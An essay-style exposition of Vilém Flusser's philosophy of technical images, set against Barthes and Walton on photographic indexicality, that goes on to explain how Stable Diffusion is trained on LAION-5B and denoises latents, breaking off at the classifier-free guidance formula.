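# Flusser's technical image and the hidden origins of AI-generated media

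## What did Flusser mean by a technical image?

Vilém Flusser (1920–1991) was a Prague-born philosopher of media who worked in Brazil and later in France. He used the term *technical image* for any picture that an apparatus produces, from the photograph to the computer image. An *apparatus*, in his sense, is a programmed device, such as a camera, that produces symbols and limits what its user can do. He contrasted technical images with *traditional images*, such as paintings, which a person makes by turning something seen or imagined into marks on a surface. Flusser argued that technical images look like windows on the world and so hide how they were made. He had cameras, television and early computer graphics in mind. Image generators, which are trained models that produce pictures and video from a prompt without a scene before a lens, arrived after his death, and much of their output looks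 like photography.

Flusser came from a family of Jewish intellectuals and began studying philosophy in Prague in 1938. According to the biography in Flusser Studies, a journal devoted to his work, he fled to London shortly after the German occupation of March 1939 and moved to Brazil in 1940. The Nazis murdered his parents, sister and grandparents. In Brazil he managed a factory for electronic transformers, among other jobs, and pursued philosophy on the side until the early 1960s, when he began teaching the philosophy of communication in São Paulo. After the military coup of 1964, he found it increasingly hard to lecture and publish. He left Brazil for good on a trip to Europe in 1971 and settled in Provence ten years later. He died in a car accident in November 1991 after giving a lecture in Prague.

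Flusser makes most of the argument in two short books. *Towards A Philosophy of Photography*, published in German in 1983, starts from the camera. The sequel followed in 1985 and was published in English as *Into the Universe of Technical Images* (2011).

Lenot's *Für eine Philosophy of Caixa Preta* reconstructs the first book's history from Flusser's letters. The photographer and publisher Andreas Müller-Pohle met Flusser at a symposium near Düsseldorf in 1981 and suggested a book on photography, though Flusser was then more interested in video. A few months after publication, Flusser told a correspondent that he had mostly wanted to define apparatus and program, and had used photography as a pretext. So the camera is an example in this theory, and reading the book only as a theory of photography misses his main aim. Flusser also rewrote the book in other languages himself. His 1984 English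 version has a "functionnaire" who plays with a "toy"; Anthony Mathews's 2000 translation, which reached far more readers, has "functionary" and "plaything". The Portuguese version's title means "Philosophy of the Black Box".

In *Flusser's Belief*, Strauss (2020) calls the first book a cautionary tale and the second startlingly optimistic. That describes the tone fairly, though in the 1985 preface Flusser sets out two possible futures: a centrally programmed society of image receivers and a society whose members make images in dialogue with one another.

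Flusser gave no proper references, so his influences must be inferred. Van der Meulen (2010), in *Between Benjamin and McLuhan*, finds the split between traditional and technical images already in Walter Benjamin's 1936 essay on art in the age of mechanical reproduction, and the contrast between alphabetic culture and media culture in Marshall McLuhan. On this reading, Flusser rejected Benjamin's view that reproduction had stripped images of their aura, and thought the old magic had only changed its form. He also saw the defeat of writing, which McLuhan welcomed, as a threat to critical thought.

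### Maps that become screens

Flusser starts with images in general, which he describes as flat surfaces that stand for something in the world. They reduce the four dimensions of space and time to two, so that people can picture what they have no direct access to. Viewers let their eyes wander over the surface, return to elements they have already seen, and connect them. Reading a picture therefore has no fixed order, and each element gives meaning to the others. Flusser calls this circular kind of meaning "magic", and his example is the cock that crows at dawn. In a world of causes, the sunrise makes the cock crow, whereas in the magical world each means the other and neither comes first.

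People make images, as they make maps, to find their way around the world. When they forget that they made the images, the images become screens that hide the world instead of opening it up, and people begin to arrange their lives according to them. Flusser calls this idolatry, and he applies the term to both the images of the ancient world and television.

According to Flusser, writing began as a cure in the second millennium BC, when some people tore the elements out of images and arranged them in rows. He argues that a line has an order that a surface lacks, and that this order led to the idea of a history in which events have causes and never repeat. Texts explain images and refer to the world only through them, so they are one step further from the world than images are. In the later book, he adds that eyes can only see a picture, but fingers can lift its elements off the surface one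 by one and count them. He therefore counts calculations as texts, along with stories and explanations.

Writing then created the same problem it was meant to solve. Readers could no longer say what images a text referred to, and lived by the text instead. Flusser calls this "textolatry" and gives orthodox Christianity and Marxism as examples. In science, he argues, readers are not even supposed to picture what the equations of relativity mean, and anyone who tries has misread them. He thinks texts had become unimaginable in this way by the 19th century, when photography appeared, and that technical images were invented to make texts imaginable again.

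He admits that the inventors of photography may not have known of this purpose. This weakens his claim, because a purpose that nobody held is hard to tell apart from an effect that a later writer reads back into events. Flusser offers no documents that would help distinguish them, and he deliberately left out earlier literature to keep the essay hypothetical. He also doesn't think technical images achieved the purpose. A model meant to make Einstein's equations imaginable turns them into a scene, which he thinks falsifies them.

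### Why "third-degree" abstractions

Flusser's count of the steps between an image and the world does not depend on anybody's purpose. A painter reduces the world to a surface, which is a first-degree abstraction. A writer takes that surface apart into a line, a second-degree abstraction. Engineers then apply scientific texts, such as those on optics and chemistry, to build a camera and its film, which produce a surface again. Flusser therefore places a photograph of a cow three steps from the animal, with images and texts in between, although it looks like a painting, which is only one step away. He concludes that traditional images mean phenomena and technical images mean concepts.

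Flusser illustrates the idea with black-and-white photography. Black is the absence of light and white is its total presence. Both are limits in optical theory, and Flusser says that neither can be found in the world outside. A black-and-white print therefore shows the world in the terms of that theory, whether or not the photographer knows any optics. The example works for tones, but the outline of a photographed cow does not come from optics in the same way, since a different cow would have given a different outline. Flusser needs the stronger claim that every element of a photograph is a concept in disguise, and he asserts it more than he argues for it.

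In his 1985 book, Flusser extends the sequence to five stages. Each stage is further from concrete experience than the one before and has one fewer dimension.

| Rung | Dimensions | How people deal with the world | Flusser's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four | concrete experience | animals and "primitive" people |
| 2 | three | grasping and shaping objects | stone blades, carved figures |
| 3 | two | observing and imagining | cave paintings |
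| 4 | one | understanding and explaining | Homer, the Bible |
| 5 | none | calculating and computing | photographs, films, television, computer screens |

Flusser's count of steps differs from the one he gave in 1983. On the ladder, a traditional image is now two steps from concrete experience and a technical image four, because he has put the handling of solid objects before the making of pictures. The change in his account of how a technical image arises matters more than the new count. Texts are held together by rules, especially those of logic and mathematics. Flusser argues that once people recognised these rules as their own and not nature's, the rules stopped holding things together and left particles: quanta in physics, bits in computing, and tiny separate decisions in the study of behaviour. Nobody can see or grasp such particles, but people can build an apparatus that gathers them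 into a surface, and can work it by pressing keys. The surface looks continuous but is a mosaic, full of gaps like a printed raster.

Flusser sums up the difference by calling traditional images "observations of objects" and technical images "computations of concepts". A painter steps back from a solid object to picture it, while the maker of a technical image works in the opposite direction, from a calculation towards something that looks solid. This description suits a computer-made picture better than a photograph on film, which is made by light reflected from an actual object. Flusser answers that film, too, only collects scattered events, the effects of photons on a silver compound, and that it does so blindly.

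Flusser said that it would be "absurdly naive" to take the ladder as a diagram of cultural history, and that he wanted it to draw attention to the steps between the rungs. He also asked why he shouldn't leave out the two million years and simply define technical images as those that owe their existence to apparatuses. He thought this too thin for what he had to say about a new way of life, yet the lexicon at the back of the earlier book gives that same definition, "an image produced by an apparatus". The short definition is safer to work with because a reader can accept it and still doubt the story about idols and scripture, but it depends almost entirely on what "apparatus" means.

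### A photographer sets the exposure

Before taking a picture, a photographer with a manual camera chooses an aperture, which is the size of the opening that lets in light, and a shutter speed, which is how long the light gets in. In 1971 the artist John Hilliard made a work out of these two choices. *The Camera That Ate Itself* (Fuller, 2005) discusses it alongside Flusser's theory. Hilliard placed a camera before a mirror, used a smaller mirror to show the settings on top of the camera, and took a picture at every combination of its seven apertures and ten shutter speeds, making seventy exposures. The prints at the upper left of the grid are blank, and almost a third of the prints, towards the lower right, are completely black. In between, the camera gradually comes into view and disappears again.

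The *program* of an apparatus is the set of possibilities built into it, and each image realises one of them. In the narrow technical sense, the program is everything a user can set the apparatus to do. Hilliard's grid, for example, shows every exposure setting of one camera. *Horizontal Against Vertical* (Toister, 2020) starts from this sense and then widens it to include the photographer's own decisions. Flusser uses the wider sense, which also covers distance, angle and choice of subject. He says only that the total number of possibilities is large but not infinite.

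A *functionary* is a user who carries out possibilities of the program while seeming to act freely. A photographer who sets the camera to the fourth aperture and the sixth speed has made a choice, perhaps for a good reason, but from seventy options that the manufacturer had fixed. In *Letter to the Editor of Leonardo*, Flusser (1986) wrote that the apparatus does what its user wants, and that users "can only want to do what the apparatus can do". Taken literally, the quoted claim is false, because a photographer can want a faster shutter than the camera has. But the photographer can't take a picture at that speed until somebody builds a different camera.

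Flusser saw this way out. Lenot points out that the English version of 1984 adds a remark about photographers who build their own cameras and so move to where the programming happens. Toister describes the artist Aïm Deüelle Lüski, who has done this for decades. Deüelle Lüski makes a new pinhole camera by hand for every shoot, some with several holes and some in which the film lies flat instead of facing the opening. The pictures come out blurred and without normal perspective. Yet Deüelle Lüski still uses commercial film and paper, whose makers have decided a good deal in advance. This fits Flusser's view that behind the camera's program lies the program of the photographic industry, behind that the program of industry at large, and so on without end.

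A *black box* is a system whose input and output people can see but whose inner workings they cannot. Flusser thinks photographers can control the camera from the outside because they know what goes in and what comes out, but they remain at the mercy of its opaque interior. Only a few pages after calling the camera a black box, he also calls it relatively simple and transparent, and anyone can open the back of a mechanical camera and watch the shutter move. Two kinds of ignorance are being mixed here. A user may not know how the mechanism works, which a repair manual would fix. The mechanism may also allow more results than anyone could survey, even with a manual. Flusser relies on the number of possible pictures when he says that no photographer, nor even all photographers together, will ever see through a well-programmed camera. This second problem does not arise if we consider only the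 seventy exposures, because Hilliard took them all.

### Why the camera is not a tool or a machine

Flusser calls the camera an apparatus, which he distinguishes from a tool and a machine. For him, a tool extends and imitates a part of the body, as a hammer does the fist, and a machine is a tool designed with the help of scientific theory. In the 1986 letter, he separates tools and machines from the apparatus by who or what stays in place. A craftsman stays and changes tools, while in a factory the machine stays and the owner replaces the workers. An apparatus and its user form a single functional unit, so neither can be singled out as the one that stays.

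Flusser also thinks that apparatuses do something different from tools and machines. Tools and machines work, meaning that people use them to take things out of nature and give them a new form, as a shoemaker uses a needle to turn hide into shoes. A camera leaves the scene as it was and produces symbols of it. He says that tools serve to change the world, while apparatuses serve to change its meaning. Putting an image on a surface takes up much of a painter's attention, but a camera does it automatically, so the photographer is free to play with the settings. Flusser regards this automation as essential to an apparatus, and it is also why he prefers to compare the camera to a chess set. The rules make chess what it is, whatever the pieces are made of, and the buyer of a camera pays more for the program than for the metal and glass.

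This leads him to the political conclusion that critics should ask who programs an apparatus, and that asking who owns it is a mistake. The advice is useful, but it underrates ownership, since the owner of a camera company can tell its engineers what to build. Flusser would reply that the owner also acts within a wider program, but by that standard nobody ever decides anything. He half concedes this when he says that his own definition of photography leaves no room for free agents and so challenges readers to refute it.

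### Origin, training basis and alteration

When an image generator replaces the camera, the question of what happened inside the box becomes several questions. Suppose a picture of a flooded street appears on someone's phone. The viewer may not know the file's *origin*, which includes whether a person photographed the street or typed a prompt into a generator, who that person was, and when they did it. If a generator produced the picture, the viewer may also not know the model's *training basis*, which is the photographs, paintings and other works it learned from. Finally, someone may have made *alterations* to the file later, such as cropping out a street sign or raising the water.

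The picture's origin and alterations make up its provenance in the strict sense, which is the history of one particular file. The training basis belongs to the model instead. It existed before the file did, and every picture from the same version of the model shares it. A viewer with a complete log of the flood picture, including the name of the generator, the hour and every later edit, would still know nothing about the works used to train the model. Nor could the viewer tell from a full list of those works whether the model made this picture.

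Real files are often less tidy than that. An editor can photograph a street and then have a generator fill in the water. The file then began in a camera, but one of its alterations has its own training basis. Viewers of ordinary photographs have always had to wonder about origin and alteration, and people retouched photographs long before computers. But a film camera has no training basis, because its designers drew on optics and chemistry, not on a stock of other people's pictures.

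## What does a technical image hide, according to Flusser?

Flusser thought that even an unretouched photograph, showing exactly what stood in front of the camera, hides something from the people who look at it. In *Image*, the opening part of his own English version of the photography book, Flusser (1983) explains this with a fingerprint. The finger causes the print and is also what the print means, so there seems to be no code to learn. A photograph seems to work the same way. Light comes off a street, passes through a lens and changes a sensitive surface, and the result looks like the last link in a chain of causes. The comparison makes fingerprints sound simpler than they are, since matching a smudged print to one person's finger takes training, but it describes how people often treat a snapshot.

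His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A technical image looks as if the thing it shows had caused it, with nobody's interpretation in between.
2. People who take an image for an effect of this kind see nothing in it to decode. They look through it as through a window, and if they criticise anything, they criticise the world they see there and not the making of the image.
3. In fact an apparatus and its operator stand between the world and the image, and together they code concepts into a picture.
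4. This coding takes place inside a black box, where viewers cannot follow it.
5. So viewers misread technical images, and critics can help them only by making the inside of the box visible, which Flusser calls "whitening" it.

Flusser thinks people trust photographs as they trust their own eyes, and normally react to what a photograph shows rather than how it was made. For example, a viewer who dislikes a photograph of a packed beach may complain about tourism without asking whether the photographer stood far away with a long lens, which makes people look closer together than they were. Flusser doesn't support this claim about behaviour with any study of viewers.

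Flusser contrasts the photograph with a painting. People looking at a painting know that a painter interpreted the scene, and that understanding the painting means working out what went on "in the head" of the painter. A camera and its user also stand between the scene and the image, but they seem to let the scene pass straight through, so people looking at a photograph may not notice that any interpretation took place. The contrast can't be about how easy it is to see inside, because a painter's head is at least as opaque as a camera.

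Flusser's English and Portuguese versions explain the black box differently. In English, he writes only that what happens between scene and picture "remains hidden". In the Portuguese version, *Filosofia da Caixa Preta*, Flusser (1985) argues that the camera and its operator together are too complicated for anyone to penetrate, so people see a channel where there is a process of coding. If the problem is complexity rather than secrecy, publishing the plans might not solve it. Flusser seems to have held on to the idea of the black box, since Lenot found that the one change he made to the text of the 1989 German edition was to emphasize it more strongly.

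Flusser describes technical images as hiding at least four different things, which he does not separate. A photograph may hide that it is symbolic and so has to be interpreted. It may hide how that particular picture was made, including the photographer's choices and the camera's limits. It may hide the scientific concepts that engineers built into the lens and the film. And it may hide the interests of the industry that sold the camera and of the newspapers, agencies and museums that distributed or displayed the picture. A viewer can know about one of these and miss the rest. For example, a film chemist knows why the grass in a print has that shade of green but may never wonder why a newspaper chose the picture.

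### What a critic would have to find out

Decoding could go on for ever, because each level of meaning rests on another. Flusser gives the example of a text in the Latin alphabet. Decoding it could mean getting from letters to sounds, from words to their meanings, from sentences to the author's intention, or from that intention to the culture in which the author wrote. For photographs, he proposes stopping at the moment someone takes the picture and asking only how the photographer's intentions combined with those he attributes to the camera.

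In Flusser's scheme, photographers want to put their own concepts into pictures, use the camera to do it, give other people models to follow, and make the pictures last for ever. He gives the camera a nearly parallel list of aims, with constant improvement in place of permanence. Cameras have no aims, but the list makes sense if the aims belong to the photographic industry, which he later says learns how to program the next model from the way buyers take pictures. A critic would ask how far the photographer bent the camera to their own purpose, by cunning, force or tricks, and how far the camera diverted the photographer towards the pictures its makers had provided for. Flusser says that this task looks small but is gigantic, because the two intentions are inseparable in any actual photograph.

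Schwendener's *Vilém Flusser's Theories of Photography and Technical Images* quotes a more practical list of questions from an essay Flusser wrote for the magazine *European Photography*. He wants critics to ask what sort of camera took the picture, where and against what political background it was made, and how it differs from other cameras on the market. Hardly any of the answers are in the picture, so a critic would need brochures, factory records and a conversation with the photographer. Whitening the box is therefore ordinary research using evidence from outside the image, which a person glancing at a newspaper can't do.

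Flusser argues that the more people take photographs, the harder it becomes to decipher them, because everybody thinks they already know how. A camera has a complicated structure but is easy to use, unlike chess, which has simple rules but is hard to play well. Anyone who writes has to master grammar and spelling, but amateur photographers only follow instructions, which get simpler with every model. They come to believe that the world appears on the film by itself. He also says that an album of holiday snaps from Italy records the places where the camera prompted its owner to press the button, and nothing of what the traveller experienced. His argument seems right about exposure and focus, which an automatic camera sets without the user's involvement. It is less convincing about framing, because anyone who has moved a step to the left to keep a rubbish bin out of a picture has learned that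 photographs leave things out.

### Why truer colour could hide more

After tracing black and white to optical theory, Flusser turns to colour. His example in the Portuguese version is a photograph of a green wood. The green in the print comes from a concept of green that chemists developed, not directly from the leaves. That concept depends in some way on the green people see, and manufacturers programmed the camera to turn the concept into an image. Flusser grants that the print's green is still indirectly linked to the leaves' green, but says the codings between them are more complex than those between the wood and its black-and-white image.

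From this he draws the perverse-sounding conclusion that colour photographs are more abstract than black-and-white ones, and that they hide this from anyone who knows no chemistry. Black-and-white photographs are therefore "truer", and the more faithful the colours become, the less truthful they are. He gives "Kodak green" against "Fuji green" as an example but doesn't explain it. Presumably he means that two brands of film give different greens for the same trees, so neither film can simply have received the colour. The example is stronger than he makes it, because someone comparing the two prints can see that coding took place without knowing how either film works. They couldn't tell this from a single print.

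The word "lie" is harder to defend. Showing a wood accurately is different from making it obvious how the photograph was produced. Accurate greens may let a forester see that a disease has reached the upper branches, but they also make it easy to forget the dyes. Flusser has shown that making a photograph more accurate can make its origins less obvious, but not that the forester is being deceived about the trees. The example of the two films even works against him, because it raises the question of which green is closer to the leaves, and that question makes sense only if a photograph can be more or less right about them.

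In the book, Flusser treats colour photography as more abstract than black-and-white, but he had recently argued the opposite. Guldin's *Coloured technical images* describes a 1982 essay in the Brazilian journal *Iris* in which Flusser treats black-and-white photography as the abstract kind. It removes the world's colours and so is at a distance from it, as a theory is, while colour photography is an attempt to get closer. Flusser calls black-and-white photography a theory made of images, and says that photographers with artistic leanings like it for the beauty of the mind rather than of the world.

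The two texts probably measure abstraction differently. The measure in the essay is how much the finished picture leaves out, which is a great deal when a wood appears in grey, while the measure in the book is the number of steps needed to produce the picture, which is higher for colour film. Either way, viewers of a black-and-white picture can see at once that the world isn't grey, which gives them a reason to think about how the picture was made. The point about concealment therefore still holds despite the contradiction, though ranking colour above black and white means little without a stated measure.

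Flusser extends the argument from colours to every other element of a photograph. As with the outline of the cow, this goes too far. Two film stocks may render the green of a wood differently and still show the same number of trees.

### The moon on a consulate wall

The interests behind a picture are the hardest thing to see in it, because they may leave no mark on its surface. Flusser groups the channels through which photographs reach people by the kind of photograph they carry. Scientific books and daily newspapers carry photographs presented as statements of how things are. Posters carry photographs meant to influence what people buy or whom they support, and magazines, exhibitions and museums carry photographs as art. He admits that these kinds can't be kept separate in theory, since every scientific picture also has a political and an aesthetic side, but says the channels still sort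 pictures into them in practice.

A photograph of a man on the moon might appear in an astronomy magazine, then on the wall of an American consulate, then in an art exhibition, and finally in a schoolboy's album. Flusser says its meaning changes each time, from scientific to political to artistic to private, even though the picture stays the same. The political meaning comes from the photograph's place on the consulate wall, so a visitor cannot find it by studying the shadows and dust in the picture.

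Photographers know about this and work with a channel in mind. A newspaper photographer knows that the editor will print only what fits the paper's program, and may try to smuggle in something that doesn't. The editor may notice and print the picture anyway, to make the pages livelier. Flusser thinks critics should study this struggle, but accuses them of making the channels invisible by taking it for granted that galleries distribute art and scientific journals distribute science. He says critics are paid to do this.

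The example shows that a picture's use can change while what it records stays the same. The photograph shows the same astronaut on the same ground in the magazine, on the wall and in the album. Flusser calls both the use and what is recorded "meaning", so it can seem that nothing about the photograph stayed fixed as it moved from one place to another.

Flusser had used the moon as an example earlier, in his 1977 text on television, *Für eine Phänomenologie des Fernsehens*. According to Mahr, he thought that viewers could tell true broadcasts from fictional ones only with the help of a commentary. Without it, watching the moon landing would be like watching science fiction. He also remarked that an actor playing a politician often looks "truer" than the politician. If this is right, the pictures alone never established that anyone had landed on the moon, and viewers had to trust the commentary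 for that.

### A newspaper photograph from Lebanon

Printed photographs usually appear next to text. Flusser's example is a newspaper photograph of the war in Lebanon, beside an article about the war's causes and effects. Readers can cut out the photograph and keep it, or tear it up to wrap a sandwich, which gives them a feeling of control that television does not. Flusser says that they read the article through the photograph, rather than using the article to explain it. They want the article to confirm what they have already seen, so it becomes a mere pretext for the image. In the picture, the tanks are bad, the children are good, Beirut in flames is hell, and the doctors in white are angels.

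Here the missing causes are printed a few centimetres away from the image, so Flusser is describing a failure of attention. His second example, a poster of a toothbrush, makes this clearer. The buyer sees tooth decay as an evil force and performs a daily ritual to keep it away. Flusser says the buyer could look up tooth decay in an encyclopaedia but would buy the brush regardless. The example suits his purpose poorly, because brushing does prevent decay, and the encyclopaedia would give the buyer a good reason to do what the poster recommends.

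The versions of the book differ on what a viewer is supposed to see in the war photograph. In Portuguese, the hidden forces that seem to show through it include "Judaism" and "terrorism". Lenot notes that the 1984 English text has "Zionism" instead of "Judaism", which names a political movement rather than a religion and a people, and that the 2000 translation also adopts this correction. The Portuguese text also calls photography a "hierophany", an appearance of something sacred. Lenot traced this phrase to a German typescript, but it disappeared before the book went to print. The idea that such a picture works like a religious image was therefore present from the start, though English readers get a milder form of it.

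Flusser thinks a critical reader can still learn to see the photograph as a result of the newspaper's program, of the party behind the newspaper, and so on. But he warns that critics who find the newspaper, the party or the advertising agency behind every picture may start to treat these as mysterious powers too. He accuses the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, of doing this. The warning applies to much talk about hidden interests. "The owners wanted it" is easy to believe about any newspaper photograph, and someone who believes it without looking into how the picture got there has only moved their faith from the picture to the explanation.

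Elsewhere in the same chapter, Flusser seems to imply that checking a picture against the world is pointless. He says that a reader who travelled to Lebanon to see the war would see the same scene as in the photograph, having learned to look at everything in photographic terms. Taken literally, this would make his own argument impossible, because he could not know that photographs misrepresent anything if nobody could ever compare them with something else. The claim makes more sense as an exaggeration about people who arrive with the picture already in their heads.

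### Is a photograph still a trace?

A different tradition starts from the fact, which Flusser plays down, that light from the scene made the picture. Its theorists often call the photograph an *index*, a sign produced by the thing it stands for, as a footprint is. The best-known book of this kind is *Camera Lucida* (1980) by the French critic Roland Barthes. Schwendener says that Barthes wrote it shortly after his mother's death and centred it on a photograph of her as a young girl, which the book does not reproduce. Barthes calls what is special about photography "that-has-been". A person must have been in front of the lens to be photographed, whereas a painter can paint someone who never existed. Barthes describes receiving a photograph of himself that he could not remember being taken. He couldn't say where it was taken, but because it was a photograph he could not deny that he had been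 there.

Barthes wrote that a photograph can lie about the meaning of a thing but never about its existence. That is a good answer to the examples from the moon and from Lebanon. Barthes could accept everything Flusser says about consulates, angels in white coats and readers who ignore the article, and still insist that the tank was in the street. According to Schwendener, critics object that Barthes relies mostly on pictures of people and that such faith in realism was out of date by 1980, but neither objection shows that the tank was not there.

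The philosopher Kendall Walton made a bolder claim in *Transparent Pictures* (1984), published a year after Flusser's German edition. He argues that people who look at a photograph literally see the thing in it, as they would through a telescope or in a mirror, though the thing may be long gone. His reason is that if the scene had been different, the photograph would have been different too, even if the photographer's beliefs had stayed the same. A painting would have been different only if the painter had noticed the change. Suppose an explorer returns with a sketch of a dinosaur. The sketch shows what the explorer believed, and an explorer who had hallucinated the animal would have drawn the same thing. A photograph would not have shown a dinosaur unless there had been something there to photograph, whatever the explorer believed.

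This already allows for much of what Flusser says. Photographers choose lenses and angles, and their pictures can mislead, but a curved mirror also distorts and people still see things in it. Walton even considers a machine that prints a description of the scene in front of it. The description would depend on the scene and not on anyone's beliefs, yet a person reading it would not be seeing the scene. One difference is that people make different kinds of mistakes. Someone looking at a photograph may mistake a house for a barn, because the two look alike, while someone reading the printout may mistake the word "house" for "hearse". Walton can therefore distinguish a code like writing from the way a photograph resembles what it shows. Flusser lacks this distinction when he calls photographs coded.

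Flusser cited nobody, and Lenot reports that Barthes's *Camera Lucida* is not in the catalogue of Flusser's travel library. Lenot would like to think that the "black box" of the Portuguese title was a reply to Barthes's "light chamber", but admits to having no proof, and Flusser's friend Maria Lília Leão proposed that title. Any reply to Barthes has to be built from what Flusser says elsewhere, and he says enough to build one.

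Flusser does not deny that light leaves a trace. In the Portuguese version, he says that people looking at technical images see concepts about the world "despite the automaticity" with which the world prints itself on the surface. The corresponding passage in his English version lacks this concession and calls the objectivity of the technical image "a delusion". His position in English is thus harsher than the one he took a year later in Brazil. In *Post-History*, another book of 1983, he writes in a passage quoted by Schwendener that apparatuses turn symptoms into symbols. The glossary of the Portuguese version defines a symptom as a sign caused by its meaning, and a symbol as a sign based on a convention. So the light from the scene is a symptom when it enters the camera, and Flusser's claim is about what happens to it afterwards.

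The camera's program determines which differences in the scene appear in the picture. On black-and-white film, a red flag and a green one can come out as the same grey. Walton's condition then holds for the flag's shape but not its colour, and a viewer can't tell from the print which colours the film has merged. John Hilliard's grid of exposures includes completely black prints that have much the same causal history as the good ones, but nobody can learn anything about the camera from them. A trace is useful only if the settings preserve it, and those settings are part of the coding that Flusser wants critics to examine.

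Newer cameras strengthen the reply. *The Non-Deterministic Apparatus* describes how a Samsung smartphone photographs the moon by merging several pictures, reducing the noise, and then using a trained model to add data from outside the scene. The article concludes that the result is "no longer an index" and only resembles the moon, because the software draws on what a moon photograph should look like. This may be too absolute, since the phone does begin with real exposures of the moon. But if a new crater appeared and the software filled in the usual surface, the picture would not show the crater. To that extent the picture fails Walton's test, and the phone's owner, having taken it in the ordinary way, would have no reason to suspect this.

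Flusser's 1985 sequel offers a more radical reply. In *Technical Image*, Nony reads it as saying that a technical image's meaning lies in what it projects, not in what it shows. On this reading, the images are "instructional programs" that direct people's behaviour, and critics can judge them only by their program. This mostly changes the subject. Someone may have published a photograph of a burning hotel to frighten people away from the city, and it may have that effect, but it can also show that the hotel is on fire.

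### Coded pictures can still inform

By Flusser's own definitions, a sign can be both a symptom and a symbol, though he treats the two as alternatives. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is an effect of the temperature, while the scale beside it is a convention that somebody had to invent and readers have to learn. Someone who reads thirty-eight degrees off it has decoded a symbol and also learned that the patient has a fever. Such a code is reliable as long as different states of the world systematically produce different readings. Photographs often meet that condition for some features of a scene and not for others. For example, Kodak and Fuji films render green differently, but either will show whether a wood has burned down.

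Flusser argues that because the technical image is coded, its objectivity is a delusion, but he uses "objectivity" in two senses without distinguishing them. If it means that a picture needs no interpretation, he is right, and his fingerprint comparison is a good warning. But objectivity can also mean that a picture can carry information about a scene regardless of what its maker believed. Flusser gives no reason to call that a delusion, and Walton's test explains how it can be true.

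This makes Flusser's demand to open the black box less grand but more precise. Viewers can learn from a photograph without recovering all the optics and economics behind it, but they do need to know which features of the scene the process preserved, and they can rarely find that out by looking. Barthes and Walton don't supply this knowledge either, because both start with something they already know is a photograph. Barthes felt certain he had been in the place he had forgotten because he knew he was holding a photograph. He would have been just as sure about a place he had never visited if someone had made a convincing enough picture of it without a camera.

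## How does an image generator make a picture, and can the picture be traced to its sources?

A generated picture of a flooded street depends on a model, a prompt and some random numbers, not on any particular street. The model depends in turn on the pictures it learned from. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, is the best example for testing how far anyone can trace a generated picture back to its sources. Its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, are public, and so was the collection of captioned pictures used to train it. A researcher therefore has a better chance of tracing its pictures than those of a closed commercial service.

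### Captioned pictures from the web

Stable Diffusion learned from pairs of images and texts in LAION-5B, a collection published by the German non-profit LAION. Zylinska (2024), in *Diffused Seeing*, puts its size at 5.85 billion captioned images and lists Pinterest, WordPress, Flickr, DeviantArt and Wikimedia Commons among the sites they came from. Internet users had posted the pictures and captions over many years for reasons of their own, and LAION's software extracted them from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The collection lists the pictures' web addresses and accompanying text rather than containing the pictures themselves, so anyone who wants to train a model has to download them.

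Zylinska argues that computer scientists treat these photographs as windows on the world, which is how Flusser thought everyone treats them. One piece of evidence is a remark by Fei-Fei Li, who led the construction of ImageNet, an earlier collection of 14 million labelled pictures. Asked why the team had used photographs, Li said they hadn't thought about it much and had probably wanted as realistic a representation of the world as possible. That is thin evidence about a whole field, but the training procedure does treat snapshots, advertisements and retouched portraits alike, as pictures paired with words.

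A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 786,432 numbers. To avoid working on all of them, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, first trained an *autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns the grid back into a picture that looks almost the same. The grid is the picture's *latent*, and the space of all possible grids is the *latent space*. In Stable Diffusion, the grid measures 64 by 64 with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth of the original. The encoder discards mostly fine detail that people hardly notice.

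### Learning to predict noise

Training consists of spoiling pictures and learning to repair them. The program takes the latent $z_0$ of a training picture, picks a random step $t$ between 1 and $T$ (often 1,000), and mixes in noise:

$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, and $\varepsilon$ is a grid of the same size, made of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $a_t$ comes from a fixed schedule and determines how much of the picture remains at step $t$. It falls from 1, where the picture is intact, to 0 or nearly 0, where only noise is left. When $a_t$ is 0.25, for example, each number in the noisy grid is half the original number plus about 0.87 times a random number from $\varepsilon$.

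The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make the *loss* as small as possible:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, $\tau(y)$ is the list of vectors a text encoder produces from it, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))$ is the noise the network predicts. The double bars and the square mean subtracting the prediction from the true noise number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. The $\mathbb{E}$ means averaging the result over captioned training pictures, random noise and steps.

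Stable Diffusion's text encoder is part of CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with texts. The denoising network compares each position in the latent grid with each of the caption's vectors, and the vectors that fit best have the most effect at that position. Rombach and colleagues used this operation, called *cross-attention*, so that the same design would also work with other inputs, such as a rough layout of the scene.

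The training loss does not depend on the photographer's name, the web address or the date unless the caption includes them. The training procedure never records the connection between a picture and its maker, so nobody has to delete it.

### From random numbers to a flooded street

Suppose a user types "a flooded street at dusk". The program fills a latent grid with random numbers, runs the network to predict the noise in it, and removes part of that predicted noise. It repeats this, commonly about fifty times, and then the decoder turns the last grid into pixels. No picture was ever under the noise, so the first prediction amounts to a guess, based on the prompt, at what sort of picture might have been there. Each later prediction builds on the result. The broad layout settles early, before details such as reflections in the water appear.

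During training, the program leaves out some of the captions, so that the same network can also predict noise without a prompt. The generator then uses the difference between the two predictions to make the picture follow the prompt more closely:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

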